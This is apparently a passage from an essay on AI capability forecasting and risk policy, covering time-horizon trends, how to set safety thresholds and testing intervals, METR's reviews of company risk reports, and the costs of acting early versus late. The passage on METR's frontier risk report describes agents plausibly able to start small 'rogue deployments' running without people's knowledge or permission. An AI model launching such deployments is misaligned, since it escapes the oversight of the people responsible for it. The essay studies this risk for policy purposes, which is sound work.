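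The paper uses information up to October 2025, and scenarios like these go out of date quickly. METR's 50% time horizon rose from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Progress therefore didn't stall at the 2025 level, though it could still stall at a higher one.

The label "progress continues" also needs a new date. Hobbs and colleagues use a trend in which task lengths double every seven months. At that pace, starting from GPT-5, AI would complete month-long software tasks with 80% success in about March 2030, which fits their scenario. If task lengths double every four months, AI would reach that level in the spring of 2028. For someone who expects the recent, faster pace to hold, "progress continues" therefore describes a slowdown, at least for tidy software tasks. Professional work that involves other people could still take until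 2030 or longer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and colleagues, covers a similar range. It says progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically. Such an assessment is hard to keep current. According to Sarma and colleagues, the report's first edition came out in January 2025 and needed two updates that autumn because AI was advancing faster than a yearly report could follow.

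When scenarios have no probabilities attached, a planner with a limited budget still has to favour some of them, and may choose the most comfortable one without admitting it. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly covered by existing plans. Defence planners do this without first agreeing on how likely each war is. Sarma and colleagues also suggest specifying events that would force planners to reconsider, such as AI completing a software project of several weeks by itself, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

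### Thresholds and safety margins

A threshold lets a decision take into account both what an AI system can do now and where it is heading. A test shows whether the present system has reached the threshold, and a projection is used to decide how far below the dangerous level to set it. That gap has to cover how much the system could improve before the next test and while people respond, plus the test's error.

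Suppose a company thinks agents become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours. It tests every six months and takes two months to respond, so the time horizon can grow for eight months before the company has acted. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 4 in that time. The company's measurements could also be too low by a factor of 2, which raises the total to 8. The company should therefore respond when it measures a time horizon of 20 hours.

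| Time between tests | Threshold if ability doubles every 4 months | Threshold if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 48 hours | 28 hours |
| 3 months | 34 hours | 14 hours |
| 6 months | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| 12 months | 7 hours | 38 minutes |

If ability doubles every two months, yearly testing requires a threshold so low that models had already passed it by early 2025. A company that tests yearly would then have to test more often or apply its precautions all the time. The table also shows why a threshold needs revision when growth speeds up, even if the dangerous level hasn't changed.

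METR has tried assessments on a regular schedule. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR looked at whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If ability doubled every four months, it would quadruple from March to November, so a finding of "not highly robust" would still hold in November only if agents had been well short of that level in March.

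### Watching the wrong threshold

A threshold can also measure the wrong thing. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, because the model was nowhere near fully automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) objected that AI could greatly speed up research long before full automation. It gave the example of AI that writes all the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the direction. By Amdahl's law, AI that did 90% of the work almost instantly could make research about ten times as fast.

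Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Five people first gave other answers, and Anthropic asked them to clarify. In the end, 15 of the 16 chose "unlikely" and one never answered directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it warned that contacting only those who gave worrying answers could bias the results towards lower risk.

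METR still agreed that the risk from this model was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible accounts of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It recommended adding an answer for chances below 1% and tracking measures that change earlier, such as research spending and the efficiency of training methods. METR's objection looked well founded after it found in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, since the company reached that pace while people still led most of the work.

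Companies can also change their thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report replaced simpler threshold definitions with more detailed ones. More detail can make a threshold easier to apply. But if a company changes a definition when a model is close to the threshold, outsiders also need the result under the old definition.

### Classifying a model before the proof is complete

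In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, and in September it classified the model as critical. Under this approach, a developer has to show that a model is below the threshold before relaxing the precautions. That makes sense when a test gives only a lower bound on the model's ability.

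Precaution can slow research. KultureGeek reports that the share of OpenAI's chips allocated to Astra's family of models fell by 59.2% in a week. Much of that computing power went to other models, so restricting one programme didn't slow the company's research by nearly as much.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" could cover almost any model, since nobody can prove that an ability is absent. A developer therefore has to say how large a chance it will tolerate, which should depend on how serious the consequences of being wrong would be.

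### The costs of acting too early and too late

The *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

A simple calculation helps to compare the two errors. Let a be the monthly cost of a precaution that isn't needed yet, b the monthly cost of lacking one that is, and p the chance that it is needed now. Keeping the precaution has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and going without it has an expected cost of p × b. The two are equal when

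p = a / (a + b)

If being late does 20 times as much harm per month as being early, the precaution is worth having once p, the chance that it is needed, passes about 5%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. A low threshold often makes disagreement between forecasters less important, because people who put the chance at 10% and 60% should both support a precaution with a 5% threshold.

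Acting early delays useful products and research, and it can write today's picture of AI into law. A law written in 2018 for "prediction machines" could have missed agents that write and run code. Repeated false alarms also make later warnings easier to ignore. Supporters of early action face another difficulty, because anyone can make the imagined harm as large as they like. If that harm is the end of humanity, even a tiny probability seems to justify any restriction for any length of time. Supporters can answer this only by accepting limits, such as stating which evidence would end the restriction and counting the harm the restriction might do.

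People who prefer to wait can argue that rules based on observed failures fit better, because real systems often fail in ways nobody predicted. But the evidence may come too late to use. If a law takes 18 months to pass and time horizons double every four months, they will be about 23 times as long by the time it passes. Some harms can't be undone, and companies may hold the best evidence and redact it. Waiting is therefore easiest to defend where harm builds up slowly, the public can see it, and governments can repair it.

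The right time to act differs by subject. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, because a dangerous ability can cause harm before many people use it, while help for workers can respond to observed changes in jobs and productivity. They also warn that a forecast that gives an event a 20% chance doesn't show whether a given action would change that chance. A government could now require companies to report serious incidents, since this costs little and is easy to reverse. Before banning a type of agent, it would need evidence that the ban would reduce the danger and not just move the work to another company or country.
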